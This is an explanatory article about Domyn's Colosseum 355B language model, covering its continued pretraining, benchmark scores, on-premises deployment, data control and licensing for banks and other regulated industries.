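# Colosseum 355B: Domyn's language model for banks and other regulated industries

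## The model, the company behind it and the customers it was meant for

Colosseum 355B is a large language model from the Italian company iGenius, which announced it on 16 January 2025 and renamed itself Domyn that June. The company aimed it at banks, public administrations and heavy industry. These customers often hesitate to send their data to a chatbot run by another company, and iGenius offered them a model they could install on their own computers, train further on their own documents and keep.

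A language model is a program that continues text, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step it calculates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses numbers called parameters, and Colosseum 355B has 355 billion of them. Their values are set in training, when the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and the parameters are adjusted slightly after each round to make the predictions more accurate. A model with more parameters can generally learn more from its training text, but it also takes up more memory, which matters a lot to customers who have to buy the machines to run it.

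*colosseum_355b_instruct_16k* (2025), iGenius' model card (the data sheet that accompanies a model), describes a text-only chat model. It supports more than 50 languages, with a focus on European ones, and handles up to 16,384 tokens at a time, perhaps 12,000 words of English.

"Regulated industry" is more a commercial label than a legal one. Domyn uses it for sectors with strict legal, ethical and operational requirements, and lists financial services, government, advanced manufacturing and defence. The list varies between announcements, and only some include healthcare. These customers can all face penalties, under the law or from a regulator, for losing control of certain information, such as a client's account history or the drawings for a weapon.

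### Crystal and the Italia models

Uljan Sharka founded Domyn in Milan in 2016 and still runs it. The company builds language models largely to drive its own product, Crystal, which answers questions about a firm's data. Crystal is an agent, a program in which a language model decides what steps to take and which tools to use. If a manager asks how loan defaults in one region compare with last year's, the model works out which database holds the answer, writes the query, runs it and puts the result into words.

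That design explains why iGenius wanted its own models. Crystal's language model receives the questions and may receive the figures that come back, so any other company hosting it would receive them too. NVIDIA's article on the making of Colosseum 355B, *Continued Pretraining of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Sovereign AI and Regulated Industries*, gives control over privacy, customisation and performance as iGenius's reason. For a time, Domyn showed Colosseum 355B by name in the Crystal demonstration on its home page.

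Before Colosseum 355B, the company published a much smaller open-source model, Italia 9B, which has 9 billion parameters (iGenius, *Introducing Italia*, 2024). It trained the model from scratch on the Leonardo supercomputer with Cineca, the university consortium that operates the machine. A few days after announcing the model, iGenius (2024) said it was seeking €650 million from investors and that its first backers had valued it at more than $1 billion. Italia 10B came next and was in NVIDIA's online model catalogue by February 2025. Its card, iGenius' *italia_10b_instruct_16k* (2025), lists the same three sectors and 16,384-token limit as the card for Colosseum 355B, and a training text of about 9 trillion tokens.

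### The argument of January 2025

iGenius launched Colosseum 355B with an argument about data. The release in which iGenius (2025) announced the model runs the steps together, but they come apart roughly like this:

1. Regulated organisations hold data that may not leave their own network, such as personal information, financial transactions and trade secrets.
2. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and answers over the internet, can work only on data that the customer sends out to it.
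3. Training a model on data merges the two for good, so nobody can later take the data back out.
4. These organisations therefore need a model that they run themselves and own.

The first step matters most, and iGenius gave a figure for it. The company wrote that about 80% of the most valuable enterprise data cannot go into centralised models, or into open models whose licence limits ownership. It cited no source and did not explain what makes data "most valuable" or which firms were asked. The figure does not appear in Pollina and Za's Reuters report on the launch, *Italy's iGenius launches Nvidia-powered AI language model for highly regulated industries* (2025), or in SiliconANGLE's *AI firm iGenius introduces Nvidia-powered LLM for highly regulated industries* (2025).

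A bank that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers sends no data outside, whatever the licence, but iGenius's 80% figure counts that case together with hosted models. The share of data that cannot leave the premises may therefore be much lower. The release doesn't give enough detail to tell, so the figure is best read as a sales claim.

Even without the number, the first step is partly right, since banks and ministries do have duties of confidentiality. But "may not leave" is too strong as a general rule. Six weeks earlier, iGenius (2024) had announced plans to offer its models as managed applications, in the cloud or on a customer's premises, to meet industry and government regulations, so it presumably thought that some regulated data could go to a cloud under the right conditions. A more defensible premise is that some data cannot leave, other data can leave under contract,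 and the proportions differ from firm to firm.

The conclusion covers both running a model and owning it, which need separate support. If the first two steps hold, a bank should run its model in-house, but it could do that with a licensed model or an open one that anyone may download. The case for ownership rests on step 3, which Domyn (2025) later illustrated by comparing putting proprietary data into a model to adding sugar to a cake. If a bank trains a model on its trading records, traces of those records end up in the parameters, so the bank has good reason to want sole control of those parameters. This is a decent argument for owning the customised copy, but it gives no reason to start from Colosseum 355B in particular.

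In the thread *IGenius Italia 10B* (2025), a contributor to an Italian mailing list raised nearly the same objection to the smaller model. The contributor wrote that the model card gave few details and that the terms of use were more restrictive than those of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and asked why anyone would prefer it to models with very liberal terms, such as Olmo or DeepSeek R1. The question also applies to Colosseum 355B, because on its public card iGenius limited the model to research and development and referred commercial users to a separate licence.

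Domyn's later conduct partly supports the objection. Olmo comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Ai2 (2026) reported in June that Domyn had developed a model that draws directly on Ai2's open releases. Ai2 also described the buyers' difficulty differently from iGenius. It wrote that many models arrive without the training data records, risk documentation or input data protections that compliance, legal and security teams need before they can approve a purchase. Ai2 was promoting its own work there, but if it is right, a bank could run a model entirely on its own machines and still be unable to approve it.

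In the release, iGenius warned that financial institutions which share sensitive data with centralised models risk exposing their trading strategies and inviting market manipulation, but it gave no example of this happening. It also said that superintelligence must be decentralised for the sake of democracy and open markets. On the day of the launch, Sharka flew to Brussels to present the model to the European Commission. He told Reuters that iGenius was already in contact with potential users in finance, heavy industry and government.

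### Rented processors, packaged software and a supercomputer of the same name

iGenius trained Colosseum 355B on rented machines. It used DGX Cloud, a service through which NVIDIA rents out large clusters of its processors together with software and engineering help. The clusters stand in the data centres of cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Amazon, and iGenius had more than 3,000 H100 processors to itself. A model for customers who distrust the cloud thus came out of the cloud. There is less of a contradiction here than it may seem, because the training text came mainly from free web documents and open repositories, and customers' files raise a different problem.

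NVIDIA also distributes the model as a NIM, a software container that packages a model with the programs needed to run it and accepts requests in a standard format. NVIDIA designed NIMs to run in a cloud, in a company's own data centre or on a workstation, which makes them attractive to a bank. However, a developer who tries Colosseum 355B on NVIDIA's website is using a hosted model, as described in step 2, and the text goes to NVIDIA's service.

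iGenius had promised that the model would fit on one H100 node for firms running it in-house, which according to the model card means eight of the processors working together. SiliconANGLE mistakenly wrote at one point that a single H100 was enough, which would have put the model within reach of almost any firm.

The name causes more lasting confusion because iGenius also gave it to a supercomputer, which it announced in December 2024, six weeks before the model appeared. The two are separate projects: iGenius trained the model on H100 processors in DGX Cloud, while the supercomputer uses NVIDIA's later Grace Blackwell chips. iGenius intended it for training and running future models with more than a trillion parameters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt*, places the supercomputer in southern Italy and describes 80 of NVIDIA's GB200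 NVL72 systems, close to 6,000 chips in all, which draw about 7 megawatts.

The machine's advertised speed is 115 exaflops, or 115 billion billion operations a second. That is about 20 petaflops per chip, a rate this generation of chips reaches only in four-bit arithmetic, which is very imprecise. Rankings of scientific supercomputers use 64-bit arithmetic, so the advertised figure is a poor guide to where the machine would rank.

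### The company since the launch

iGenius became Domyn on 5 June 2025. The new name derives from "domain", and the company explained it as a sign that customers should own their domain of intelligence. Its next large model arrived in April 2026, when Domyn (2026) released Domyn Large, with about 260 billion parameters, on Microsoft's Foundry platform. The ownership terms are more explicit than anything in the launch release for Colosseum 355B: a client gets permanent and exclusive ownership of its customised model, including the parameters and the recipe for pretraining. Customers may run Domyn Large on their own premises or as a managed service in Microsoft's cloud. The second option would make little sense if the first premise of January 2025 held without exceptions.

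Two months later, on 19 June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, as the winner of a competition to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is to cover all 24 official languages of the EU. The prize is computing time, which Domyn (2026) put at up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. In a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 葉 (2026) named two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation as partners and reported that the model was planned to have roughly 500 billion parameters and be released in 2027. The decision reflects Domyn's standing, but a prospective buyer can learn little from it about Colosseum 355B, because the Commission was choosing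 a team to build a new model.

In August 2026 Stanciuc reported, citing the news site Sifted, that Domyn had raised about $1.1 billion, some 90% of it as debt and the rest, roughly $110 million, from investors in its shares. Stanciuc interprets this as the financing of a company that is buying hardware, and the money was indeed meant for the Colosseum supercomputer. Domyn has spoken of investing $10 billion over three years and reaching €1 billion in revenue in that time. According to trade reporting, its recurring revenue is in the tens of millions a year, so the debt is large relative to the size of the business.

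By September the company had recently been valued at $2 billion, according to *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026). Sharka accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to support their valuations ahead of their stock-market listings and to buy time. Both firms insist that their fears are real and come from private testing of models that Sharka has never seen. VandeHei notes that Sharka sells a competing product.

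Domyn's news that autumn was about its other products. On 20 October it released Domyn Edge, a model with only 4 billion parameters. The next day, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) listed Domyn among the companies that use Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models, to make custom models and agents. In November the Abu Dhabi climate fund ALTÉRRA became a customer for Domyn's AI platform, as reported in *ALTÉRRA and Domyn partner on sovereign AI for climate investing* (The Datatech Times, 2026), which the outlet drafted from the company's announcement.

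Colosseum 355B was still available in 2026, but it had become less prominent. NVIDIA listed it and Italia 10B that year as free endpoints, hosted versions for developers to try. In June, heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* described both as predecessors of Domyn Large that remained available as NIMs. On a later version of its website, Domyn offers one model for mission-critical work and a lightweight one, and uses the name Colosseum for the supercomputer. A bank that asked Domyn for a large model in December 2026 would probably be shown Domyn Large.

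## How the model was built and how it scores

Domyn built Colosseum 355B by continuing the pretraining of an existing language model, called the base model. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction on a large new body of text, starting from the parameter values that the earlier training reached. It costs less than training a model from scratch because the earlier training already covered grammar, many facts and several programming languages, so a second developer pays only for what it wants to add.

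The new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, because each step can change every parameter. A model trained only on bank reports would get better at those and worse at almost everything else, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. According to NVIDIA, Domyn guarded against this by keeping the proportions of code and of different languages close to those in the original training text. It then added specialised sources on finance and reasoning. NVIDIA does not give the share of finance text, which matters in a model meant for banks because keeping the mixture close to the original limits how much finance text it can include.

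### Two months on 2,880 processors

Domyn got its cluster within a week of signing up and finished continued pretraining within two months. The work had three phases.

The first went into making the run efficient. A model this large has to be split across dozens of processors, and each spends part of its time waiting for results from the others. Engineers measure efficiency as utilisation, the useful arithmetic the processors do as a share of their theoretical maximum. Domyn got 25% with the base model's default settings, which spread each copy of the model over 96 H100s. It then fitted each copy onto 64 and had the processors exchange results while still calculating, and utilisation rose to 40%. At that rate the same work takes five-eighths of the time. The result is good but not exceptional. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives 41% to 42% for NVIDIA's training of a model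 of nearly the same size on the same kind of processor.

In the second phase Domyn enlarged the model to 355 billion parameters by adding several layers, each of which processes the output of the layer before it. NVIDIA doesn't explain how the new layers' starting values were set. Domyn also lengthened the context, the amount of text the model can handle at once, from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. The longer texts and extra layers reduced utilisation to 33%. Each copy of the model now occupied 320 H100 processors, and nine copies trained in parallel on different text, for a total of 2,880 H100s.

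The third phase changed the number format from BF16, which stores each parameter in two bytes, to FP8, which uses one. H100s have special circuits for one-byte arithmetic, and each training step became 1.15 times faster. But a one-byte number can take only 256 values, so very large and very small quantities get lost, and training can diverge, meaning that the model's errors start to grow instead of shrinking. Of the several remedies Domyn tried, the best was reducing the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, at the first signs of divergence.

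iGenius presented Colosseum 355B as a model whose pretraining customers could continue themselves. In the launch release, it wrote that they could do this without highly specialised skills because the model fits on one H100 node. But training takes far more memory than running the model, because the software has to keep several extra numbers for every parameter. According to NVIDIA, Colosseum 355B needs 80 H100s, or ten nodes, just to load for training, and a saved copy of the training run takes up about 5 terabytes. NVIDIA adds that only proficient model builders are likely to attempt continued pretraining at this scale. A bank with a single node could run the model and might manage one of the lighter methods that train a small set of added parameters, but it could not continue the pretraining as Domyn did.

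### From predicting text to answering questions

After continued pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Domyn addressed this in two steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 1 million examples of requests with good answers. The requests included factual questions, analytical problems and coding tasks.

The second step, Direct Preference Optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Domyn used about 100,000 examples and went through them roughly three times. It generated the rejected answers with its best fine-tuned version of the model and removed pairs in which the two answers were almost alike. In NVIDIA's sample pair, about the year of Magna Carta, the preferred answer is 1215 and the rejected one is a refusal.

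Domyn relied largely on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, to choose among the resulting versions, and later published the model's IFEval score. That score probably slightly overstates how well the model handles new requests, because the same test was used to select it.

### The base model was probably NVIDIA's own

Neither NVIDIA's post nor iGenius's model card names the base model. The post describes it only as a state-of-the-art foundation model with a 4K context. The published figures very closely fit one candidate, Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA trained between December 2023 and May 2024. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Nemotron-4-340B-Base*, anyone may build new models on it and use them commercially.

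The best evidence comes from adding up parameters. Nemotron-4 340B has 331.6 billion parameters in its 96 layers and another 9.4 billion in its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back.

- One layer: 331.6 billion ÷ 96 = 3.45 billion parameters
- Four more layers: 4 × 3.45 billion = 13.8 billion
- Total: 331.6 + 13.8 + 9.4 = 354.8 billion

This alone is weak evidence, since adding enough layers to any large model will bring it close to 355 billion parameters. But Domyn (2026) later published the dimensions of Colosseum 355B, and it has exactly 100 layers. Its hidden size, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, is 18,432, the same as in Nemotron-4 340B. Domyn also gave the width of the block inside each layer, and a layer with those dimensions and Nemotron-4's design again has 3.45 billion parameters.

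Smaller details also match. Nemotron-4 340B has a 4,096-token context, and NVIDIA trained it with each copy spread over 96 processors, the default that Domyn inherited. Both models have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, because Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues report in *Domyn-Small* that Italia 10B, which Domyn trained from scratch, has it too. iGenius's model card is stronger evidence, because it links developers who want to customise Colosseum 355B to NVIDIA's instructions for Nemotron.

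Neither company appears to have confirmed the identification. In its *Summary of training data* (2026), a disclosure about Domyn Large required by the EU's AI Act, Domyn named Colosseum 355B as the parent model but did not name any earlier model. The identification is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because it is hard to see what other model would fit all the figures. If it is right, NVIDIA had already done about four-fifths of the training, measured in tokens, before Domyn began. Domyn would then have relied on NVIDIA for much more than rented processors, which bears on the question of control.

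The inference also helps with a disagreement about how much text went into the model:

| Source | Base model | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's post on the training | 8 trillion tokens | 2.5 trillion |
| iGenius's model card | 9 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Domyn's post of April 2026 | 11 trillion | 2 trillion |

Nemotron-4 340B was trained on 8 trillion tokens and then on 1 trillion more in a final stage, so 8 trillion and 9 trillion can both be right. The 11 trillion figure looks like a mistake, because it equals the model card's total, which already includes the 2 trillion tokens that Domyn seems to have counted twice. The company's training-data summary supports this. It gives 11.1 trillion tokens for Domyn Large, which must include the text used to train Colosseum 355B.

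The remaining candidates are 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, and we can't tell which is right from the length of the run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. At the 37% utilisation that Domyn reached with FP8, 2,880 H100s would need about 47 days for 2 trillion tokens and 58 days for 2.5 trillion. Both fit into two months, though 2.5 trillion barely does.

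### What FP8 does for a customer

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 640 GB. In FP8, Colosseum 355B's parameters take up 355 GB, which leaves 285 GB for working data such as conversations in progress. In BF16 they take up 710 GB, which is too much for one node. For BF16, the model card therefore specifies two H100 nodes or one node of the later H200, which has more memory.

In the release, iGenius claimed that FP8 cuts the cost of running the model by 50%. It published no measurement, and the figure probably comes from the same calculation, using one node instead of two. The saving is real for anyone who would otherwise run this model in BF16, but it is not an advantage over a competing model that also runs in FP8. NVIDIA had already sized Nemotron-4 340B to fit on a single node in that format.

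iGenius also wrote that the model was "pre-trained using FP8 precision", which suggests the whole of its training. NVIDIA describes FP8 only in the third phase of continued pretraining, after two phases in BF16. If the base model was Nemotron-4 340B, its 9 trillion tokens came before any of this.

A developer can also run a model in FP8 without training it in that format, by converting the parameters afterwards. Training in FP8 may let the model adapt to the coarser numbers and avoid any accuracy it would lose in conversion. iGenius said that conversion typically causes some loss. This is plausible, but the company did not compare Colosseum 355B with a converted BF16 version, so the size of any benefit to customers is unknown.

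### The published scores

iGenius published a handful of test results on the model card. Nemotron-4 340B is the natural yardstick for them because, if it was the base model, the difference between the two shows roughly what Domyn's work added. NVIDIA released it in a base version and in an "instruct" version, which had gone through fine-tuning and preference training.

| Test | What it measures | Colosseum 355B | Nemotron-4 340B |
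|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions in 57 subjects, % correct | 82.04 | 81.10 (base) |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice school science questions, % correct | 94.81 | 94.28 (base) |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in two-turn conversations, marked out of 10 by GPT-4 | 8.11 | 8.22 (instruct) |
| IFEval, by request | % of requests in which the model obeyed every instruction | 78.34 | 79.9 (instruct) |
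| IFEval, by instruction | % of single instructions that the model obeyed | 80.02 | 86.1 (instruct) |

The gains are small. The 0.94-point difference on MMLU is about 130 questions out of some 14,000, and the difference on ARC-Challenge is about six out of nearly 1,200. On ARC-Challenge, Colosseum 355B was also given five solved examples before each question, while Nemotron-4 340B was given 25 according to NVIDIA's report, or none according to its model card. Such a small difference under different conditions doesn't show which model is better.

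Colosseum 355B scored slightly lower than NVIDIA's instruct version on both chat tests, even though Domyn had used IFEval to select its model. But NVIDIA's training was more elaborate. After Direct Preference Optimization, NVIDIA's model had scored only 61.7 and 72.7 on the two IFEval measures, and it reached its final scores through three more rounds of training with another method.

The IFEval result is also odd. Obeying every instruction in a request is harder than obeying any single one, so the percentage of requests obeyed in full is normally well below the percentage of individual instructions obeyed. The gap is 6 to 11 points for all five models that have both figures in NVIDIA's comparison, but only 1.7 points for Colosseum 355B. The model's failures may be concentrated in a few requests, or iGenius may have scored the test differently.

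Flat scores are not necessarily a failure, because Domyn used MMLU partly to check that the model had retained its knowledge. By that measure, quadrupling the context and adding layers did no visible harm. But the model card has no tests for most of what Domyn set out to add. It lists none on finance or long documents, and none in Italian or any other European language except English. MMLU includes some accounting and economics, but Domyn reported only the overall score. A bank therefore cannot tell from these results whether the finance text in the training data made any difference.

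The tests were also dated when the model came out. They were standard for models from 2023 and 2024, and in NVIDIA's 2024 comparison Qwen-2 72B, an open model with about a fifth as many parameters, had already scored 84.20 on MMLU. iGenius called Colosseum 355B state of the art in January 2025, but these results do not support that claim. The leading models now score so close to the maximum on MMLU and ARC-Challenge that the tests hardly separate them. Domyn's own progress shows more clearly how far models have advanced. In May 2026 Angarano and colleagues reported an IFEval score of 79.9 for Domyn-Small, which is about the same as Colosseum 355B's score, though Domyn-Small has only 10 billion parameters.

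### Domyn Large, a smaller and retrained version

Unlike newer "reasoning" models, Colosseum 355B answers without first writing out intermediate steps. Domyn Large is a smaller version of Colosseum 355B that the company trained to reason.

Domyn first pruned the model by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest. It then trained the pruned model to reproduce the full model's probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. In a first attempt, Domyn cut the model from 100 layers to 80, and average test scores fell by about 15 points. It settled on 90 layers and a width about a tenth smaller, which left roughly 260 billion parameters. Average scores fell by 2.3 points, with the largest drops in coding and in languages other than English. The pruned model has fewer layers than Nemotron-4 340B had before Domyn added layers to it.

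Domyn then continued pretraining the smaller model on about 50 billion tokens, with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, and fine-tuned it on 2.5 million examples, some of which included worked reasoning. The company also reported that Domyn Large handles many simultaneous requests much better than Colosseum 355B, whose response times grow rapidly under load.

For Domyn Large, the company did publish results from tests closer to its customers' work. Domyn (2026) lists the model's scores in Microsoft's catalogue as 85.2 on MMLU, 48.0 on writing database queries in SQL, the standard query language, and 35.1 on writing them in Cypher, a language for databases of linked items. Domyn says the model beat its competitors on both query tests. If the scores are percentages of queries that returned the right result, as Domyn's description suggests, the model got more than half of the queries wrong on both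 tests. This is a concern because Domyn's Crystal depends on such queries.

Another test measured how much unsafe content the models could recognise. Domyn Large caught 77%, compared with roughly 50% for two open competitors from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. Catch rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, because a model that flagged everything would catch 100%.

Domyn's own Financial Services AI team ran these tests, but it published the method, the code and samples of the data, so outsiders can repeat them. That makes the results better evidence than the scores on Colosseum 355B's model card. However, the team tested Domyn Large after its retraining, so a bank cannot apply the results to the older model.

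### Outside evaluations

Nobody outside Domyn seems to have published a test of Colosseum 355B. Stanciuc wrote in August 2026 that Domyn had compared its larger model for mission-critical work with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that no one had independently reproduced the comparison. She did not name the model, but it may well have been Colosseum 355B. An older Domyn web page, *Foundational LLMs for mission-critical use cases*, offered a model with 355 billion parameters and introduced the benchmark chart as an analysis of "Domyn Large". The choice of rivals also suggests this, since both date from 2024 and Domyn used newer ones for comparison in April 2026.

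Two other evaluations relate to Domyn, but neither tested Colosseum 355B. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the company's summary of its training data in *Domyn Large* (2026) but did not test any model. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali proposed a way to measure how harmful a model's answers to attempts at financial misuse are in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), but all three work for Domyn, and they tested its small model.

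## Data control: what running the model in-house does and does not secure

Data control is a customer's power to decide where its data goes, who can read it and which models learn from it. At the launch, iGenius wrote of "an isolated end-to-end experience", and SiliconANGLE reported that a firm running Colosseum 355B behind its own firewall would keep "complete control". That promise combines four questions:

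1. Where does the model process prompts and outputs?
2. Who can read them?
3. Does anyone use them for training?
4. Who may keep, change and reuse the model itself?

Data control depends on how the customer uses the model. Suppose a bank wants its staff to be able to ask the model about client records, such as which clients in Turin have a fixed-rate mortgage that ends next year. The bank could use NVIDIA's hosted trial, run a NIM container on its own machines, or train its own copy of the model on the records.

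| | Hosted trial | NIM on the bank's machines | Copy trained on client records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | On NVIDIA's service | On the bank's machines | On the bank's machines, but the training may need rented ones |
| Readers | The bank's staff, and NVIDIA if it chooses to review traffic | Whoever the bank lets in | The same people, but any user might draw out records from the training data |
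| Training | Not under NVIDIA's general terms | Only if the bank decides to | Yes, by design |
| Rights to the model | The bank gets no copy | Depend on Domyn's licence | Depend on the licence, and perhaps on Domyn's consent to the changes |

### The hosted trial

Colosseum 355B has no information about the bank's clients, so the bank would have to put their records into the prompt. The sample code on iGenius's model card sends the prompt to a server run by NVIDIA.

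In *Clarification On Trial API Use*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user called Madison89 asked what happens to content sent to the trial API. Users in the thread read the terms as allowing NVIDIA to use, store and modify the content during a session to provide the service, but not to keep it afterwards, with some exceptions. Another clause lets NVIDIA monitor or review the content. NVIDIA's representative confirmed that the company uses the content only to provide the service, unless it discloses otherwise for a particular service. She did not say whether copies might remain in a cache or log, and referred users back to the terms.

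The bank doesn't need to resolve this, because the trial isn't meant for client records. In the trial notice reproduced on SourceForge's *NVIDIA NIM* page, NVIDIA asks users not to upload confidential or personal data without express permission and says it logs their use for security. The bank could still learn something by testing the model on invented clients.

### A container on the bank's own machines

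A NIM container can run on a machine with no internet connection. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* guide describes the procedure. The container does not include the model's parameters, so an engineer first downloads them on a connected machine, then copies everything to the isolated machine, on a portable drive if necessary. The container starts there without network access or passwords for NVIDIA's services. The guide suggests checking the setup by blocking all outgoing traffic, restarting the model and sending it a test question.

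Data control is the strongest part of the case for Colosseum 355B. NVIDIA promises that with a NIM, sensitive data never leaves the customer's infrastructure, and a bank can test this. If the model still answers with every outgoing connection blocked, it doesn't need to send prompts to anyone. The bank would also have to check the software around the model, which could still copy chat histories to an outside monitoring service.

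The guide covers NIMs in general. The model card lists a NIM as one way to deploy Colosseum 355B, but iGenius's 2026 page in NVIDIA's catalogue shows only the label for the hosted version. A bank should confirm that it can still get the NIM container before buying machines to run it.

Once the model is running, the bank has to connect it to the client records. The usual method is retrieval, in which a separate program finds the relevant records and adds them to the prompt. Colosseum 355B can take in only about 12,000 words at a time, far too few to cover the files of every client in Turin, so for the mortgage question the program would have to query the database and pass on only the results.

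Running the model in-house does not stop retrieval from showing employees records they have no right to see. A mortgage adviser, for example, may be allowed to see her own clients' files but not those of a colleague's clients or the bank's directors. The model cannot enforce that rule, because it answers from whatever is in the prompt. The retrieval program has to check the employee's rights before it fetches anything. If it instead searches the database with an administrator's account, any employee who can ask the model a question can reach every record an administrator can.

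Conversation records need the same protection because they hold many sensitive answers in one place. Domyn sensibly recommends tamper-proof audit logs in its model card for the later Domyn Large, but the bank still has to decide who may read them.

The supplier's staff may have access too, if the bank buys Crystal along with the model. iGenius' *Terms and conditions* (2022) for Crystal subscriptions gives the company's customer managers access to the customer's Crystal environment for set-up, training, testing and support. Under the same terms, the company owns "aggregate data", meaning de-identified data that it derives from the customer's material or usage. These terms govern the Crystal subscription, not Colosseum 355B, and de-identified statistics are much less sensitive than client files. Even so, the terms would be hard to reconcile with the bank having complete control of its data.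 The company has since reissued the agreement as Domyn's *Terms and conditions* (2025), and a bank should check both points in that version.

The software itself can also have flaws. NVIDIA scans NIM containers for known vulnerabilities and publishes a container with a serious one only if it attaches a risk assessment. It also signs each container so that customers can detect tampering, and lists the software inside. NVIDIA issues regular updates because new flaws turn up after publication, but an isolated machine does not receive them automatically. The bank's engineers have to carry each update in by hand, and until they do, an intruder already inside the bank's network could exploit the flaws it fixes.

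### A copy trained on the bank's records

Continued pretraining, the third route, is probably the worst in-house option for client records. It is also the one iGenius promoted most, writing that it would let organisations "own their AI brain".

Language models memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word, especially passages that occur many times. If the bank trains the model on client records, an employee might use a well-chosen question to extract a client's details that they aren't authorised to see. A database can have access permissions to prevent this, but a model's parameters cannot. iGenius's warning that a model merges permanently with its training data applies equally to a model on the bank's own servers.

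The records would also go out of date, since a balance the model learned in March may be wrong in April. Continued pretraining needs at least ten nodes, and a bank that rents them from a cloud company has to upload its records to that company, which running the model in-house was meant to avoid. Training only a small set of added parameters takes less hardware, but those parameters can memorise client details too.

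The bank would do better to leave client records in the database and have the model retrieve them as needed. If it trains the model at all, it should use material that every user may see, such as product rules and the bank's own terminology. A bank that keeps its secrets out of the training data has much less reason to insist on owning the model, which weakens the January 2025 argument that ownership is necessary because training leaves secrets in a model.

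When a bank runs Colosseum 355B in-house, its prompts need not leave the bank. This removes one important risk, that an outside provider reads, keeps or loses the data. It does not protect against employees who look at data they shouldn't or security updates that are installed late, and training on client records adds a risk of its own. NVIDIA's post on the training goes further, saying that businesses can be confident in the model's security, "knowing none of their information or IP is ever compromised". No way of running a model can guarantee that, and the post reports no security test of the model.

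### What the licences allow

For uses beyond research and development, the model card refers users to a separate licence agreement on the company's website. Neither the card nor the launch release summarises its terms, so a bank would have to read the agreement before relying on any promise of ownership.

Domyn's published licence for Domyn Large, last updated in March 2026, gives some idea of how the company writes such terms, although the agreement for Colosseum 355B may differ. It allows commercial use without a royalty, but under these conditions:

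- The licence is "limited" and "revocable", and the model remains Domyn's exclusive property.
- The customer needs Domyn's written consent to modify the model, and fine-tuning counts as modification.
- With that consent, the customer owns the modified version but not the underlying model.
- Domyn can end the licence if the customer breaks any term or uses the model in a way that Domyn considers harmful. The customer must then delete its copies.
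- Domyn can change the terms at any time by publishing new ones.

The third condition gives the bank less than it seems to, because a modified model still contains the original. If the bank trained a small set of extra parameters, it would own those, but they would not work without the original model. If it retrained the whole model, the licence does not specify how to separate the bank's part from Domyn's. In either case, the bank could lose the use of its version if Domyn ended the licence.

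This doesn't fit well with the company's advertising. An older Domyn web page offered its 355-billion-parameter model under an "open-enterprise license" with "full, permanent ownership ensured". In April 2026, a month after the date on the published licence, Domyn made a similar promise to clients of Domyn Large under a licence of the same name. The promises and the published licence could be consistent if the published licence covers anyone who obtains the model without a contract, while paying clients sign a better one. The published licence does include an invitation to ask for a commercial licence. If paying clients do sign separate contracts, each client's ownership depends entirely on its own contract, and a bank's lawyers would need to check whether theirs includes the word "permanent".

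The launch release criticised open models that come with "a limited ownership license". On the published evidence, the same criticism applies to Colosseum 355B, since many open models at least allow commercial use.

Press reports nevertheless described the company's models as open source. The Star's *Italian startup iGenius and Nvidia to build major AI system* (2024) applied the term to iGenius's models in general, and Digital Watch's *iGenius unveils new AI model for regulated industries* repeated it when reporting the launch of Colosseum 355B. iGenius (2024) had encouraged the description by speaking of training "open-source generative AI" on its planned supercomputer. The term fits some of the company's smaller models. But open source normally means that anyone may use, change and share the software for any purpose, and a restriction to research and development rules that out.

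The weights (the parameter files) do not seem to be openly available either. A search of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found no copy. A bank would probably get the model through the NIM, since NVIDIA includes access to all NIM containers in its paid AI Enterprise licence. The bank would then need two licences, one from NVIDIA for the software and one from Domyn for commercial use of the model.

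### American suppliers and European sovereignty

Domyn markets its models as sovereign AI, a loose term for AI that a country or organisation can run without depending on foreign powers. A sceptic could object that Colosseum 355B depends on American suppliers at every stage. NVIDIA supplied the processors, the software and probably the base model, and its American cloud partners hosted the training. The dependence seems likely to continue, because Domyn plans to apply what it has learned to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. It told clients that NVIDIA's plans for Nemotron should give them confidence that their own models will keep improving.

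A model on the bank's own machines keeps working whoever supplied it. According to NVIDIA's guide, an isolated container needs no contact with NVIDIA to start or to answer questions, so neither NVIDIA nor the American government could switch it off remotely. Running the model in-house also helps keep prompts confidential. American authorities can order American companies to hand over data they hold, even on servers in Europe, but NVIDIA holds none of the prompts that stay inside the bank.

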